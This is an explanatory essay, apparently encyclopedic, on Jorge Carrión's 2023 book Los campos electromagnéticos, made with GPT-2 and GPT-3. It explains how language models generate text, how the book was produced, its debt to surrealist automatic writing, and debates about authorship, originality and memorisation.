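# Jorge Carrión on artificial writing, authorship and creativity

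## What did Carrión make with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and how?

Jorge Carrión (born 1976) is a Spanish novelist, essayist and cultural critic. In 2023 he published *Los campos electromagnéticos* ("The Electromagnetic Fields"), which he made with Taller Estampa, a Barcelona collective of artists and engineers, using GPT-2 and GPT-3, two text-generating programs from the American company OpenAI. The book is partly an essay about what he calls artificial writing (*escritura artificial*), meaning writing by or with such programs, and partly an example of it. The publisher, Caja Negra of Buenos Aires, presents it as the first book in Spanish on which people and machines worked together, and the bookseller Bookish uses the same description on its page for the book.

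Carrión was already working on technology. According to Rodrigo (2023) in *Inteligencia artificial*, *Contra Amazon* (2019) deals with publishing and reading under algorithms that exist to sell, and *Lo viral* (2020) is a pandemic book that draws on science fiction and recent technoscience. In the University of Geneva's *Entrevista del 12 de diciembre de 2023 con Jorge Carrión*, he said both came from his interest in how algorithms change the way people deal with culture. He gave the example that a library catalogue with no Tarantino films returns nothing for "Tarantino", while Netflix returns a hundred films anyway. His podcast *Solaris* (2020–2021), a series of "sound essays", won an Ondas, a Spanish broadcasting prize, according to Telos' *Las lecturas sobre inteligencia artificial de Jorge Carrión*. His novel *Membrana* (2021) takes the form of a museum catalogue from the year 2100, and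 its artificial intelligence narrators speak as a feminine plural "we". Carrión was imitating machines in that novel, whereas *Los campos electromagnéticos* includes a program that Taller Estampa trained to imitate him.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition, in which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

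p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. To generate text, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats, without checking whether the result is true. After the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a well-trained model gives most of the probability to Canberra and a little to Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

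A prompt is the instruction or opening text that a user supplies and the model continues. Fine-tuning, which Carrión calls refinement, is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which makes the model more likely to use the vocabulary and writing habits found in them. The collective Taller Estampa trained a text model of its own for *The Infinite Talk*, using transcripts of lectures at the CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture. The CCCB's account of the work describes such networks as systems of statistical imitation.

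GPT-2, from 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters in its largest version, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, according to García Recoaro (2024), in *Los campos electromagnéticos*. Carrión (2023), in *La escritura artificial*, a part of his introduction published separately as an article, reports that GPT-3 learned from 45 terabytes of compressed web text, which its makers filtered down to 570 gigabytes. He also writes that such networks train "con millones de parámetros" (with millions of parameters), which confuses the parameters, the values that training adjusts, with the text a network trains on.

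GPT-2 and GPT-3 are different programs from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022 after training its model further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. The book came out just as ChatGPT was becoming famous, and people confused the names from the start. Marcuzzi (2023), who interviewed Carrión for the Argentine news agency Télam, calls his GPT-2 model "a chatGPT-2", and Rodrigo writes of ChatGPT "in its versions 2 and 3", but no such versions existed. A reader who expects GPT-2 to converse and follow instructions like ChatGPT will misjudge Part 02 of the book in particular, because GPT-2 only continues a text.

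### From the proposal to the printed book

The idea came from Taller Estampa, a collective that had worked on artificial intelligence since 2017, when it began *El mal alumno* ("The Bad Pupil"), a "critical pedagogy for artificial intelligences". The collective also made the installations *Auspices* (2019) and *Martian Species* (2021), according to Tabakalera, an arts centre in San Sebastián. Rodrigo writes that around 2021 its members invited Carrión to look at their neural-network projects, with the aim of putting them to critical and literary use. The project then took its title and model from a recent Spanish translation of *Les Champs magnétiques* ("The Magnetic Fields", 1920), the founding work of surrealist automatic writing by André Breton and Philippe Soupault. Carrión presented the finished book in Buenos Aires in March 2023.

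Yagmour Figuera (2023) describes the book's four parts in *Escrituras no-creativas de la IA*. Carrión's introduction, "Theories and Practices of Artificial Writing", sets out the history and the argument. Part 01, which has the same title as the book, contains poems, stories, letters, short essays and question-and-answer exchanges made with GPT-3, along with some of the prompts. Part 02, "An Artificial Writing of the Practices and the Theories", reverses the introduction's title. It is signed "Jorge Carrión Espejo" ("Jorge Carrión Mirror"), the name of the GPT-2 model that Taller Estampa trained on Carrión's library and his own books. In the epilogue, Carrión explains how he and the collective produced and edited the two machine-written parts.

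### Part 01: new titles for an old book

Carrión told Marcuzzi that Part 01 is a free remake, a new work that openly rewrites an existing one. He and Taller Estampa took the titles in Breton and Soupault's book, replaced something in each with a digital counterpart, and gave GPT-3 each new title as a theme. "The Mirror without Silvering", which opens the French book, became "The Pixel Mirror". The last title, "The Masks and the Coloured Heat", became "The Masks of the Avatars". Other themes include hackers, surveillance, Google Earth, quantum computing, Twitter and big data.

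For "The Pixel Mirror", GPT-3 produced something close to product copy, about how people sometimes have a distorted idea of their own appearance and how the pixel mirror is a useful tool that shows every detail without distortion or interpretation. This is followed on page 52 by the sentence "Solo el mirror" (only the mirror), which Yagmour Figuera quotes. Carrión left stray English words like "mirror" in the Spanish text on purpose, to show "que el sistema traduce para entenderse con nosotros" (that the system translates to make itself understood to us), as he explains on page 128. GPT-3 also sometimes replied to his prompts in English, which he blames in the epilogue on a "lógica colonial" (colonial logic), and he put those replies through Google Translate.

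A simpler explanation is that English dominated the text GPT-3 learned from, and Spanish business prose is full of English. When Carrión asked the model whether it was creative, the answer on page 63 mentioned thinking "out of the box" and called creativity one of its main "assets", words a Spanish-speaking consultant might use. The use of Google Translate also makes it harder to judge GPT-3's Spanish style from this book, because some of the Spanish is a machine translation of GPT-3's English rather than GPT-3's own Spanish.

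Carrión put certain questions more than once. One of them asked for the first book written by an artificial intelligence, and Yagmour Figuera collected and checked four replies:

- *El código del diablo* ("The Devil's Code"), by the cyberpunk novelist Carolyn Meinel (page 54). Meinel is a real author, but she writes about hacking and not fiction.
- *The Little Prince*, by Antoine de Saint-Exupéry (page 59).
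- *The Life 3.0 Code*, published in 2019 (page 85). The nearest real book is *Life 3.0*, which the physicist Max Tegmark published in 2017.
- Nobody knows for certain, but the estimate is the year 2025 (page 93), which was two years after the book came out.

Such inventions are usually called hallucinations, though GPT-3 produced them the same way it produces all its text. The question calls for a title, an author and a date, and GPT-3 supplied tokens that commonly fill those places. When the program chooses tokens partly by chance, the same prompt can produce different text each time, and one odd token near the start can change the rest of the answer.

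The replies about the model itself come from the same mechanism. Asked how it had started writing, GPT-3 produced "En el colegio, en clase de lengua, como todo el mundo" (at school, in language class, like everybody else). García Recoaro reports that when asked whether androids dream of electric sheep, it produced a cheerful yes and added that the sheep are sweet and soft. People wrote nearly everything in the training text, so the probable continuation of a question about how someone started writing is a person's answer. Yagmour Figuera attributes the human-sounding replies to a design intended to hide the machine, but the design need not have had that aim.

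### Part 02: training the mirror

For Part 02, Carrión wanted a program that wrote like him. In the epilogue he lists three sets of training texts. One was a large number of published texts in Spanish, which enabled the model to generate the language. Another contained classics, general works on contemporary technology and culture, and books that had mattered in his own education. The third was his own articles, essays and novels. He told Marcuzzi that the model was refined on his own books last, and he thought this mattered more than the other training texts.

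Carrión also prints the six settings the program used to generate the text. Their names match those in Transformers, a free software library from the company Hugging Face, so Taller Estampa probably used that library, though this inference rests on the names alone. The table compares Carrión's values with the defaults in Hugging Face's *Generation*, the library's reference page.

| Setting | In the book | Default | What it does |
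|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 | Divides all scores before the program turns them into probabilities; at 1.0 it changes nothing, lower values favour the likeliest tokens, and higher values even out the chances. |
| Top-k | 50 | 50 | Keeps the 50 most probable tokens and drops the rest. |
| Top-p | 1.0 | 1.0 | Keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to this figure; at 1.0 it drops none. |
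| Sampling | on | off | Draws the next token by lot, weighted by probability, instead of always taking the most probable one. |
| Beams | 2 | 1 | Develops two candidate continuations side by side and ends with the one that is more probable as a whole. |
| Repetition penalty | 2.0 | 1.0 (none) | Lowers the score of every token that the text already contains. |

If the inference is right, the temperature, top-k and top-p values are the library's defaults. Somebody would then have chosen only the sampling, beam and repetition penalty settings, and of these the penalty is the unusual one.

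It was meant to stop programs of this generation from getting stuck repeating themselves. In Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, a small relative of GPT-2 that always takes the most probable token continues "I look forward to" with "seeing you all again!" and then produces only line breaks. Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce proposed taking the score of each token already used and dividing it by a fixed number, θ, before turning the scores into probabilities.

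Suppose the program is choosing between two words at a temperature of 1.0, and a word already used scores 4 while a new word scores 3. The program raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6 and 20.1, so the used word has a 73% chance of being chosen (54.6 out of 74.7). A θ of 2.0 halves its score to 2. Since *e*² is 7.4, its chance falls to 27% (7.4 out of 27.5). Keskar and colleagues advise a θ of about 1.2, which lowers the score only to 3.33, so the used word is still more likely to be chosen, at 58%.

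The effect also grows with the size of the scores. Scores of 20 and 19 give the used word the same 73% chance, since only the gap between them matters, but halving the 20 cuts that chance to about 1 in 8,000.

A repetition penalty of 2.0 is severe. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), which documents a Swedish language model, reports a systematic search for good values from 1 to 2, so Carrión's figure is at the top of that range. Keskar and colleagues also meant their 1.2 for a program that always picks the most probable token, whereas Jorge Carrión Espejo ran with sampling on, which already reduces repetition. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), recent chat models largely work without a repetition penalty because they are better trained.

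Carrión found the model's writing correct in grammar and syntax, Yagmour Figuera reports, "pero sin coherencia o sin una coherencia que podamos descifrar" (but without coherence, or without one we can decipher). The repetition penalty of 2.0 may have contributed, though this is inference. An essay holds together partly by returning to its key words, and the penalty makes the program less likely to repeat any word. But it applies equally to *de*, *la* and *que*, which every Spanish paragraph needs, so one would expect the grammar to suffer first, and Carrión says it held up. Perhaps his editing repaired it. GPT-2 was also a weak model by the standards of 2023, and Keskar and colleagues warn that their method works only where a model has learned sufficiently reliable probabilities. Running the same model again with a penalty of 1.2 would help to separate these causes.

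### The word "Visions"

According to one sentence in Part 02, artificial intelligences have begun to pass for intelligent beings, "y nos han dado un nombre: Visions" (and they have given us a name: Visions). The sentence puzzled Carrión, who admits in the epilogue (p. 129) that he cannot find where in his books the English word comes from.

But his own books were only one of the three training sets. The word "Visions" may have come from the general works on technology, since Spanish writing on that subject quotes a lot of English. It may also have come from GPT-2's original training. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on some 40 gigabytes of web text, overwhelmingly in English, and if Taller Estampa started from that trained model, some of the English would have remained after the training on Spanish texts. Or the word may have been in none of the texts. A program that builds words out of parts can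 produce one that was not in its training data, and "Visions" is close to the Spanish *visiones*.

Carrión does not say whether the collective fine-tuned OpenAI's trained GPT-2 or used only its architecture and trained it from scratch on the three sets, so it is unclear which explanation is correct. Published accounts of the book also don't give the size of each set or how much output he discarded. If the English was left over from OpenAI's training, that training still influenced the output after fine-tuning more than he suggested to Marcuzzi.

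### Who did what

In Geneva in December 2023, Carrión described the work as co-writing. He supplied the questions, prompts and instructions and decided the scales and criteria, the models wrote the text, and he edited it. That account leaves out Taller Estampa, the collective that proposed the project and, according to the publisher, worked with him to program and feed the GPT-2 system. *Collective Estampa*, a profile from the Barcelona design school EINA, lists the book among the collective's own publications.

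Carrión's editing included smoothing out many of the glitches, keeping others on purpose, and running the English replies through Google Translate. Readers see only the final text, so they mostly can't tell how much of a given sentence came from Carrión, the models or Google Translate, which complicates any claim about who its author is. He told the Geneva students that he had enjoyed the experiment and learned a lot from it, but that he did not expect to use artificial intelligence in his own writing for the time being. He explained that he writes journalism quickly and enjoys it, but dislikes editing.

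## What does he take from surrealist automatic writing and collage?

Carrión edited what the models wrote, but the book he was remaking, *Les Champs magnétiques*, began as an attempt to write without correcting anything. André Breton, 23, and Philippe Soupault, 22, wrote it in the spring of 1919. Breton had been noticing sentences that came to him as he fell asleep, such as one about a man cut in two by a window. He had also met soldiers with war trauma at the Val-de-Grâce military hospital in Paris, and he was increasingly interested in Freud's method of free association, in which patients say whatever comes into their heads.

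In his introduction to *Los campos magnéticos* (2021), the Spanish translation that Carrión read, Julio Monteverde describes how the two poets worked. They gave themselves between two weeks and a month, and wrote across a table from each other for up to ten hours a day, stopping when nothing more came. They varied their speed, from the pace of an ordinary letter to a feverish rush that could empty the mind. They wrote some passages as dialogue, and Soupault put a random title at the top of each blank page. The results surprised them because the writing seemed to have a single tone, with no trace of either man's style.

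Breton turned the experiment into a general method in the first *Manifesto of Surrealism* (1924). He told writers to find a place that helped them concentrate, become as passive as they could and forget talent, their own and everyone else's. They should then write with no subject in mind, too fast to remember the words or be tempted to reread them. He defined surrealism as "pure psychic automatism", a dictation of thought free from the control of reason and any aesthetic or moral concern.

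### From automatic to automated writing

Carrión bases his argument on a comparison between the 1920s and the present. Following Freud, Breton, Joyce, Woolf and others took literature from conscious to unconscious writing. This gave it new subjects and styles, and it never went back to nineteenth-century ideas of fine writing. He argues that machine learning is now causing a similar transition, to automated writing, which a decade of predictive text has already got people used to. He says of his own book that "también es colectiva, también es una invocación" (it is also collective, it is also an invocation), and that it too marks a turn in history. But he says the surrealists made literature out of a part of their own minds, whereas he invites machines to take part in the writing.

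The first similarity, that both books are collective, holds up fairly well. Two people wrote the 1919 text, and many thousands wrote the text that GPT-3 was trained on. But Breton and Soupault chose to work together, while most of the people whose writing was used to train GPT-3 didn't know they were contributing to anything.

By "invocation" Carrión means that the writer acts like a spiritualist medium and calls up fears, memories and desires. Breton and Soupault took a technique from nineteenth-century mediums but, according to Monteverde, they insisted that the voice came from inside them and not from another world. A language model's words come from outside the writer, so Carrión's book is closer to a séance than theirs was.

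His claim that there is no way back rests on surrealism's influence, which is hard to dispute. But automatic writing itself lost ground to ordinary poems in the surrealists' own magazine, and by 1933 Breton was calling its history a continuous misfortune. For the second transition, Carrión could offer only the speed of recent progress as evidence, and he cites the philosopher Amy Ireland for the idea that speed defines artificial intelligence. Speed had a different purpose in 1919, when Breton and Soupault wrote fast to stop themselves judging the words, whereas a language model would produce the same text at half the speed.

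### Strindberg, Oulipo and a laptop in a car

Carrión traces his line of descent back past surrealism to the Swedish playwright August Strindberg. In 1894 Strindberg exposed photographic paper to the night sky without a camera or lens, often after wetting it with developer. He called the pictures celestographs, but the "stars" in them come from dust, air pollution and chemical reactions. Carrión describes Strindberg as still experimenting when surrealism began in the 1920s, although he died in 1912.

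The celestographs suit Carrión's argument better than most of his other examples because a chemical process made the marks, not anyone's unconscious, and it took a viewer to see them as stars. Readers of the GPT-2 text in Part 02 do much the same when they find meaning in it.

He then compares the séance with the exquisite corpse, a surrealist game in which several people add to one drawing. In both, as in automatic writing, people sit round a table and make a story together. He goes on to trace automatic writing and improvisation through Jackson Pollock, John Cage, Oulipo, the Situationist International, jazz, hip-hop and appropriation art, in which artists present existing images or texts as new work. The list is so broad that it is hard to say what he would leave out.

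Oulipo, a French group founded in 1960, fits awkwardly alongside the surrealists. Its writers work under strict rules, such as never using a certain letter, and its co-founder Raymond Queneau had broken with the surrealists and distrusted their idea of inspiration. Oulipo fits better in Carrión's other line of descent, the short history of "predictive literature", his name for literary works generated by computer. In a review of the book for *Pasavento*, Grande Rosales (2025) explains that Carrión treats automated writing as the latest form of a combinatorial tradition that includes Oulipo, hypertext and digital literature. A language model has something in common with both lines because it combines fixed calculation with chance.

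Carrión calls the first books written by artificial intelligence the incunabula of our time, borrowing the term for the earliest printed books. In a review for *De Signos y Sentidos*, Cescut (2023) reports that Carrión divides them into books that people and machines wrote together and books that machines wrote alone, which can be nearly unreadable.

Carrión's main early example is *1 the Road* by the American programmer and artist Ross Goodwin, which he calls the "primera novela algorítmica" (first algorithmic novel, p. 30). *La inteligencia artificial como medio anarchivista en el campo literario* (Rodrigo-Mendizábal, 2024) describes how Goodwin put a laptop in a car and connected it to a camera, a microphone and a GPS receiver. As he drove, a neural network generated text from the scenes outside, the conversation inside the car and the coordinates. The network was an LSTM, an older design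 than GPT-2 that processes text in order and carries a memory of what came before. Goodwin made the journey in 2017 with Google's support, wanting to recreate the feeling of Jack Kerouac's road trips, and the book came out in 2018.

Whether it was the first depends on what counts. Rodrigo-Mendizábal also covers *The Day a Computer Wrote a Novel*, which he dates to 2014. A Japanese team led by Hitoshi Matsubara generated it with a program and then edited it. Saum-Pascual, a professor of Spanish at Berkeley, goes back to the 1950s in *Lost in the Fields*, her essay on Carrión's book, citing Christopher Strachey's program for generating love letters. She sees a real difference between such programs and GPT-3, because most of the earlier ones were closed systems that followed rules their makers understood, while nobody can trace where a particular GPT-3 sentence came from.

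### Remakes, remixes and collage

Carrión told Marcuzzi that the remake interests him as a practice that literature shares with art, film and music. He gave two literary examples, both rewritings of Borges. In *El Aleph engordado* ("The Fattened Aleph", 2009), the Argentine writer Pablo Katchadjian keeps Borges's story "The Aleph" and adds new text throughout. The Spanish novelist Agustín Fernández Mallo reworks a whole Borges collection in *El hacedor (de Borges), Remake* (2011). Appropriation was already part of Carrión's own work, according to *A creative membrane*, a study of what he wrote between 2019 and 2022.

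Part 01 of Carrión's book is a looser remake than Katchadjian's, in which readers can still find Borges's sentences. Carrión kept only the titles, in altered form, and mostly remade the procedure.

Grande Rosales argues that this weakens the book's claim to break with the past. When a writer remakes a canonical text, readers pay attention to the act of remaking it, which belongs to what she calls the "tradición de la ruptura" (tradition of rupture). The avant-garde has been breaking with the past for over a century, and museums and universities know how to receive it. She sees the same pattern in *1 the Road*, which repeats with a machine what Kerouac's *On the Road* did in its day. She also thinks that a finished, edited book loses the openness of a live experiment, and suggests that software readers could use themselves would have been more consistent.

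Carrión accepts part of this in advance. In a passage on page 43 that Grande Rosales quotes, he says that the conception, writing and editing of *Les Champs magnétiques* are at least as interesting as its text. But if the gesture of making such a book is what counts, and readers already know that gesture, anything new in his own book has to come from the machines.

Carrión says very little about collage. In *La escritura artificial* he writes about appropriation and improvisation but never uses the word "collage". In *Scenarios of the Imminent Future* (2023) he prefers a term from music, writing that "Literature has always been a remix, post-production". He explained at the University of Geneva that his book on Barcelona's passages alternates his own texts with quotations, on the model of Walter Benjamin. He uses the word "collages" in *Nocilla Project*, a piece on Fernández Mallo, where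 he says that Fernández Mallo's could only come from "illogic, dreams, accidents".

Collage is a poor description of what GPT-3 does. A collage artist cuts out existing pieces and puts them side by side, and the pieces often remain recognisable. GPT-3 builds its text token by token, and Carrión insists that it does not plagiarise a single phrase from the internet. His own selecting and arranging of the output is closer to collage. So is a section that Breton and Soupault added to *Les Champs magnétiques* at proof stage, which they put together from fragments they had already published in magazines.

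### How far the likeness goes

The two books differ most clearly in where the text came from. Yagmour Figuera describes surrealism as a movement inward, into the mind, and writing with artificial intelligence as a movement outward, into a dialogue with a machine and its store of data. Breton and Soupault believed that an unexpected image revealed something in themselves. Carrión told Marcuzzi that an unexpected metaphor from the machine had moved him, but he had no reason to think it revealed anything about him.

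The two books differ less in their approach to correction than one would expect from the manifesto. Breton put the pieces of *Les Champs magnétiques* in order, made the fair copy and took it to the publisher. Monteverde lists rereading and retouching among the temptations that later spoiled the practice. The surrealists regarded their retouching as a failure, whereas Carrión made editing his share of the work. Soupault's random titles also gave each page a starting point, much as Carrión's prompts did, so the manifesto's ban on choosing a subject was not absolute in practice.

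The strange images are a harder problem for the analogy. Breton and Soupault's generation took from the poet Pierre Reverdy the idea that an image is stronger when the two things it joins are further apart. But a language model favours probable tokens, and it produces a surrealist image when it predicts badly or when sampling picks an unlikely token.

Carrión came close to saying this himself. In December 2023 he told the University of Geneva students that algorithms were writing in a very surrealist way, and that artificial images and videos looked surrealist because the systems were still searching for a more lifelike way to represent reality. On page 47 of the book, in a passage Yagmour Figuera quotes, he uses "surrealist" as a criticism, calling the machines' style "pobre, inconexo, surrealista" (poor, disconnected, surrealist).

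In Geneva, Carrión described the book's GPT-2 essay as very surrealist, really a delirium. The stronger GPT-3 wrote the other machine-written part, the remake of the surrealist classic, and some of it reads like product copy. The likeness to surrealism was therefore probably a feature of weak models. Saum-Pascual takes a similar view, that GPT-2 and GPT-3 succeeded as literature because they were weird, and that the weirdness was about to disappear.

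### Saum-Pascual's objection

Saum-Pascual also questions the step from "automatic" to "automated". She draws on the scholar Madeleine Chalmers, who points out that the two ideas seem opposed, because the surrealists wrote automatically to express a human subject, while a company automates a job to remove the human subject from it. If so, Carrión may be presenting a reversal of surrealism as its next stage. But his argument gains some support from Chalmers's observation that surrealist writing never came straight from the unconscious, because pens, paper and typewriters had always shaped it.

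Most of the objection comes from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who died in 2020. He used the word "exosomatization" for moving abilities such as memory out of the body and into tools. Writing is an early example. Some of these tools help people remember and think together. Others cut people off from remembering and turn them into consumers of whatever an industry supplies, and whoever controls such tools gains power over how people think. Stiegler feared that heavy automation would make people lose the ability to think and the social bonds that politics depends on.

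Saum-Pascual believes language models make this danger more serious. They predict and correct words while a person is still forming the thought, which removes the pause in which people reflect. She also objects to the data and labour that companies used to build them. She argues that a writer who hands the work to such a model becomes the curator of a company's product.

She tested this on herself by writing part of the essay with ChatGPT (GPT-4-turbo). She asked it to summarise paragraphs, suggest transitions and turn bullet points into prose in her own style. When she requested a passage on the writers Milton Läufer and Rafael Pérez y Pérez, it added a book by Katchadjian that she had not mentioned. It also got Stiegler quite wrong, in a confident tone. She eventually ended the collaboration and wondered whether she had started to write like a bot.

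One scholar's experience with one essay cannot show that people lose the ability to think. She noticed the mistake about Stiegler because she had read him, and her judgement was clearly still working. The long-term worry is more about a student who first meets Stiegler through ChatGPT and might accept the wrong version. Testing it would take years of following people who write with these systems and people who write without them.

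### Exobrains and allies

Carrión also believes that people think partly with things outside their bodies, but he is much more hopeful about it. He calls these technologies exobrains (*exocerebros*) and "nuestros aliados tecnológicos" (our technological allies), and he invites them to tell stories, develop ideas and make beauty, with people or even beyond them. He told Marcuzzi that humans and devices are already hybrids, and that everyone collaborates with machines and with other people, living and dead. The alternative he sees is that humans dominate whatever they consider unworthy, or that algorithms dominate humans, as he thinks they already do on the stock market.

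Carrión is critical of the companies too. Grande Rosales quotes his call on page 133 to hack and distort the system, and finds it hard to reconcile with his fascination for what the system produces. Saum-Pascual does not reject working with machines. She takes up the philosopher Yuk Hui's proposal to treat artificial intelligence as a prosthesis that extends human abilities, but says it matters a great deal who made this exobrain and why.

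The two models in Carrión's book show why ownership matters. OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full, so Taller Estampa could train its own version. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and shut down the original models in January 2024, so nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun Part 01's prompts on the model that generated the responses.

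## Who is the author, and can a machine have style or originality?

*Los campos electromagnéticos* credits GPT-2 and GPT-3 alongside Carrión and Taller Estampa. Rodrigo finds this unusual in a printed book and thinks only the people involved are really its authors. Carrión's own statements about who wrote it vary.

### Writer, editor, architect, assistant

Carrión told the Geneva students that the models wrote and he edited. But he says on page 130 of the book, in a passage Yagmour Figuera quotes, that GPT "no tiene la habilidad o el talento o la capacidad de desarrollar ideas" (does not have the ability, talent or capacity to develop ideas). If both statements are true, the models could not develop ideas and Carrión had to supply them. Celebrities similarly supply the ideas for books that ghostwriters write, and the celebrity's name goes on the cover.

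His descriptions of the writer's new job conflict too. In *Scenarios of the Imminent Future*, Carrión says that people who let a program generate most of their text become designers and editors. Such a writer is "at once an architect and a DJ", who draws up plans and makes new music partly from other people's melodies. But Grande Rosales quotes page 41 of the book, where the traditional roles are reversed and "ahora nosotros somos los asistentes de la máquina" (now we are the machine's assistants).

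An architect decides what to build, while an assistant tidies up what someone else has decided. Both descriptions can be right if they apply to different jobs. The page 41 passage is mainly about translators, journalists and writers who check whether information is authentic, trace the origin of images and correct a machine's text. Rodrigo concludes from it that authorship now lies in checking and correcting. That can't be enough, because a proofreader does both without becoming the author. Carrión also decided what to ask for and what to keep.

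Carrión gave a more useful test in the University of Geneva interview, while talking about emails written with GPT-4. The sender signs the email, so a sender who doesn't know what a cylinder is cannot sign a text containing the word "cylinder". On this view, the author is whoever can answer for the words. Carrión can do that for most of Part 01. It is harder for Part 02, which is signed by his mirror, since he says he can't make out any coherence in it and doesn't know where the word "Visions" came from.

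In the published extract from his introduction, Carrión also says that *Les Champs magnétiques* began a slow realisation that all creations are fundamentally collective. This is a reasonable view of literature, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 in particular should get credit. A novelist's teachers, editors and favourite authors also contribute to a novel, but their names don't go on the cover. Carrión hasn't given up on individual authors either. In Geneva he defended the idea of the "work", in the classic sense of something an author makes, against "content".

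Daniel Escandell Montiel is less patient with the question. In *El capitaloceno contra la creatividad*, published in Cuadernos Hispanoamericanos, he calls it a cliché to announce that an AI wrote your book. He thinks the announcement might matter if the book had some substance and hadn't needed massive human intervention, but Carrión's book needed a good deal of intervention.

### Barthes, Rivera Garza and Goldsmith

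The idea of the author as a solitary genius is fairly recent. In *El autor en la caja negra*, Achugar (2026) links it to Romanticism and contrasts it with Borges's remark that all authors are one author. The best-known attack on the idea of the solitary genius is "The Death of the Author" (1967), by the French critic Roland Barthes. He argued that a writer's life and intentions do not determine what a text means. He saw a text as a fabric of quotations from the surrounding culture, which the writer can only mix and which come together in the reader.

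Carrión does not mention Barthes in the published extract, in *Scenarios of the Imminent Future*, or in the Télam and Geneva interviews. Rodrigo-Mendizábal, discussing AI in general rather than Carrión's argument, suggests that Barthes might see it as confirming his thesis, because for Barthes nobody owns the language they write in. *El texto orgánico. Del libro de arena a los LLMs* (2026) also brings Barthes into a discussion of writers who wanted a literature that could do without them.

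Carrión could have made good use of the essay, in which Barthes lists surrealist automatic writing and the surrealists' habit of writing together among the things that weakened the author's prestige. But Barthes's argument is about where readers should look for meaning. It allows a reader to find meaning in Part 02 even though nobody put it there, but it doesn't settle who did the work or who should get paid.

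The Mexican writer Cristina Rivera Garza addresses those last two questions. She uses "disappropriation" (*desapropiación*) for writing that incorporates other people's words and keeps their contribution visible, so that the material doesn't simply become the new author's property. Carrión mentions disappropriation twice in the extract without defining it or naming her.

Carrión's book meets Rivera Garza's standard only in part. According to Grande Rosales, Jorge Carrión Espejo was trained on a library that ranged from great classics to books by Carrión's writer friends, and the book records that library as training data. GPT-3 learned from too many people for anyone to credit them. Carrión comes closer to Rivera Garza's position in *Scenarios of the Imminent Future*, where he says companies must return their profits from language models to the people who created the words. He thinks a universal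 basic income would be the fairest way to do this.

Yagmour Figuera prefers a third idea, "uncreative writing", from the American poet Kenneth Goldsmith. Goldsmith's writers copy, recycle, filter and rearrange existing text, and their skill lies in what they choose and where they put it. One of Yagmour Figuera's examples is Milton Läufer's *Discronía de un instante* (2020), a program that reorders the sections of Salvador Elizondo's novel *Farabeuf* for every visitor. Yagmour Figuera asks whether a language model does the same with its training texts. The comparison is loose, because every sentence in Läufer's version is Elizondo's, while GPT-3 mostly produces sentences that nobody wrote before. Carrión's own selecting and cutting fits Goldsmith's idea better.

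### Ten ideas from GPT-4

Carrión ran a small test of originality in March 2023. He listed ten changes he expected in writing and publishing, then asked GPT-4 for ten. He told the Geneva students that GPT-4 came up with seven of his, although it had not developed them as he had. Tenement Press printed both lists with *Scenarios of the Imminent Future*, so readers can check his count. The numbers in brackets give the position in Carrión's list.

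| GPT-4's item | Nearest point in Carrión's list | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mass production of texts | Commercial authors will generate pages wholesale (2) | Loose |
| 2. Help with characters and plots | Programs will suggest plots and characters and relieve writer's block (1) | Clear |
| 3. Correcting style and grammar | None | None |
| 4. Help with editing | Writers will become editors (2) | Loose |
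| 5. New literary language | None | None |
| 6. Content to suit each reader | Personalised literature (5) | Clear |
| 7. Interactive stories | None | None |
| 8. Discovering new talent | Automated reports will help publishers choose manuscripts (4) | Loose |
| 9. Metadata and synopses | Programs will draft blurbs and author biographies (4) | Clear |
| 10. Authorship and ethics | Ethics committees (9) and copyright (10) | Clear |

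Four items on GPT-4's list clearly match Carrión's points, and the total reaches seven only if all three loose matches count. One of the loose matches is nearly a contradiction, since in GPT-4's fourth item the program edits the writer's text, while Carrión has the writer edit the program's. Counted the other way, at most six of Carrión's ten points appear on GPT-4's list, unless the videogame versions of books he mentions under point 7 count as interactive stories.

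Carrión explains the overlap by saying that literature recombines words and ideas already in circulation, and that the same ideas are in the training data. He compares it to Einstein, who worked out the relativity of time without having read an article in which Henri Poincaré had raised the idea 20 years earlier. (Poincaré's essay on measuring time came out in 1898, seven years before Einstein's paper.) The four clear matches support his explanation, because personalised stories and help with writer's block were common ideas in early 2023.

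The points missing from GPT-4's list are more interesting. They include new books by dead authors, which Carrión connects with the Spanish novelist Carlos Zanón's continuation of another writer's detective series, and a split between human and machine literature like the one in chess. In both cases he applies to publishing something he knows from elsewhere. Nine of GPT-4's ten items are services that a program could offer.

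He ran this only once and has not said what prompt he used. A better test would be to put the same question to GPT-4 many times and to ten other novelists. If the novelists also matched four of his points, we would learn little about machines from the overlap.

### Does a model copy?

Carrión writes in the extract that GPT-2 and GPT-3 produce text "sin plagiar ni un sintagma de internet" (without plagiarising a single phrase from the internet). Taken literally, this can't be true of any fluent writer, since everyone reuses phrases. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) gives "two cups on the table" as an example of five words that a model could produce by coincidence. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before concluding that a model has memorised a passage.

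Some models pass that test easily. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, counting 0.1% or more as a success. That threshold is demanding, because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Text that a model hasn't memorised almost never comes close to 0.1%.

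Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. When the researchers gave it the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced nearly the whole text.

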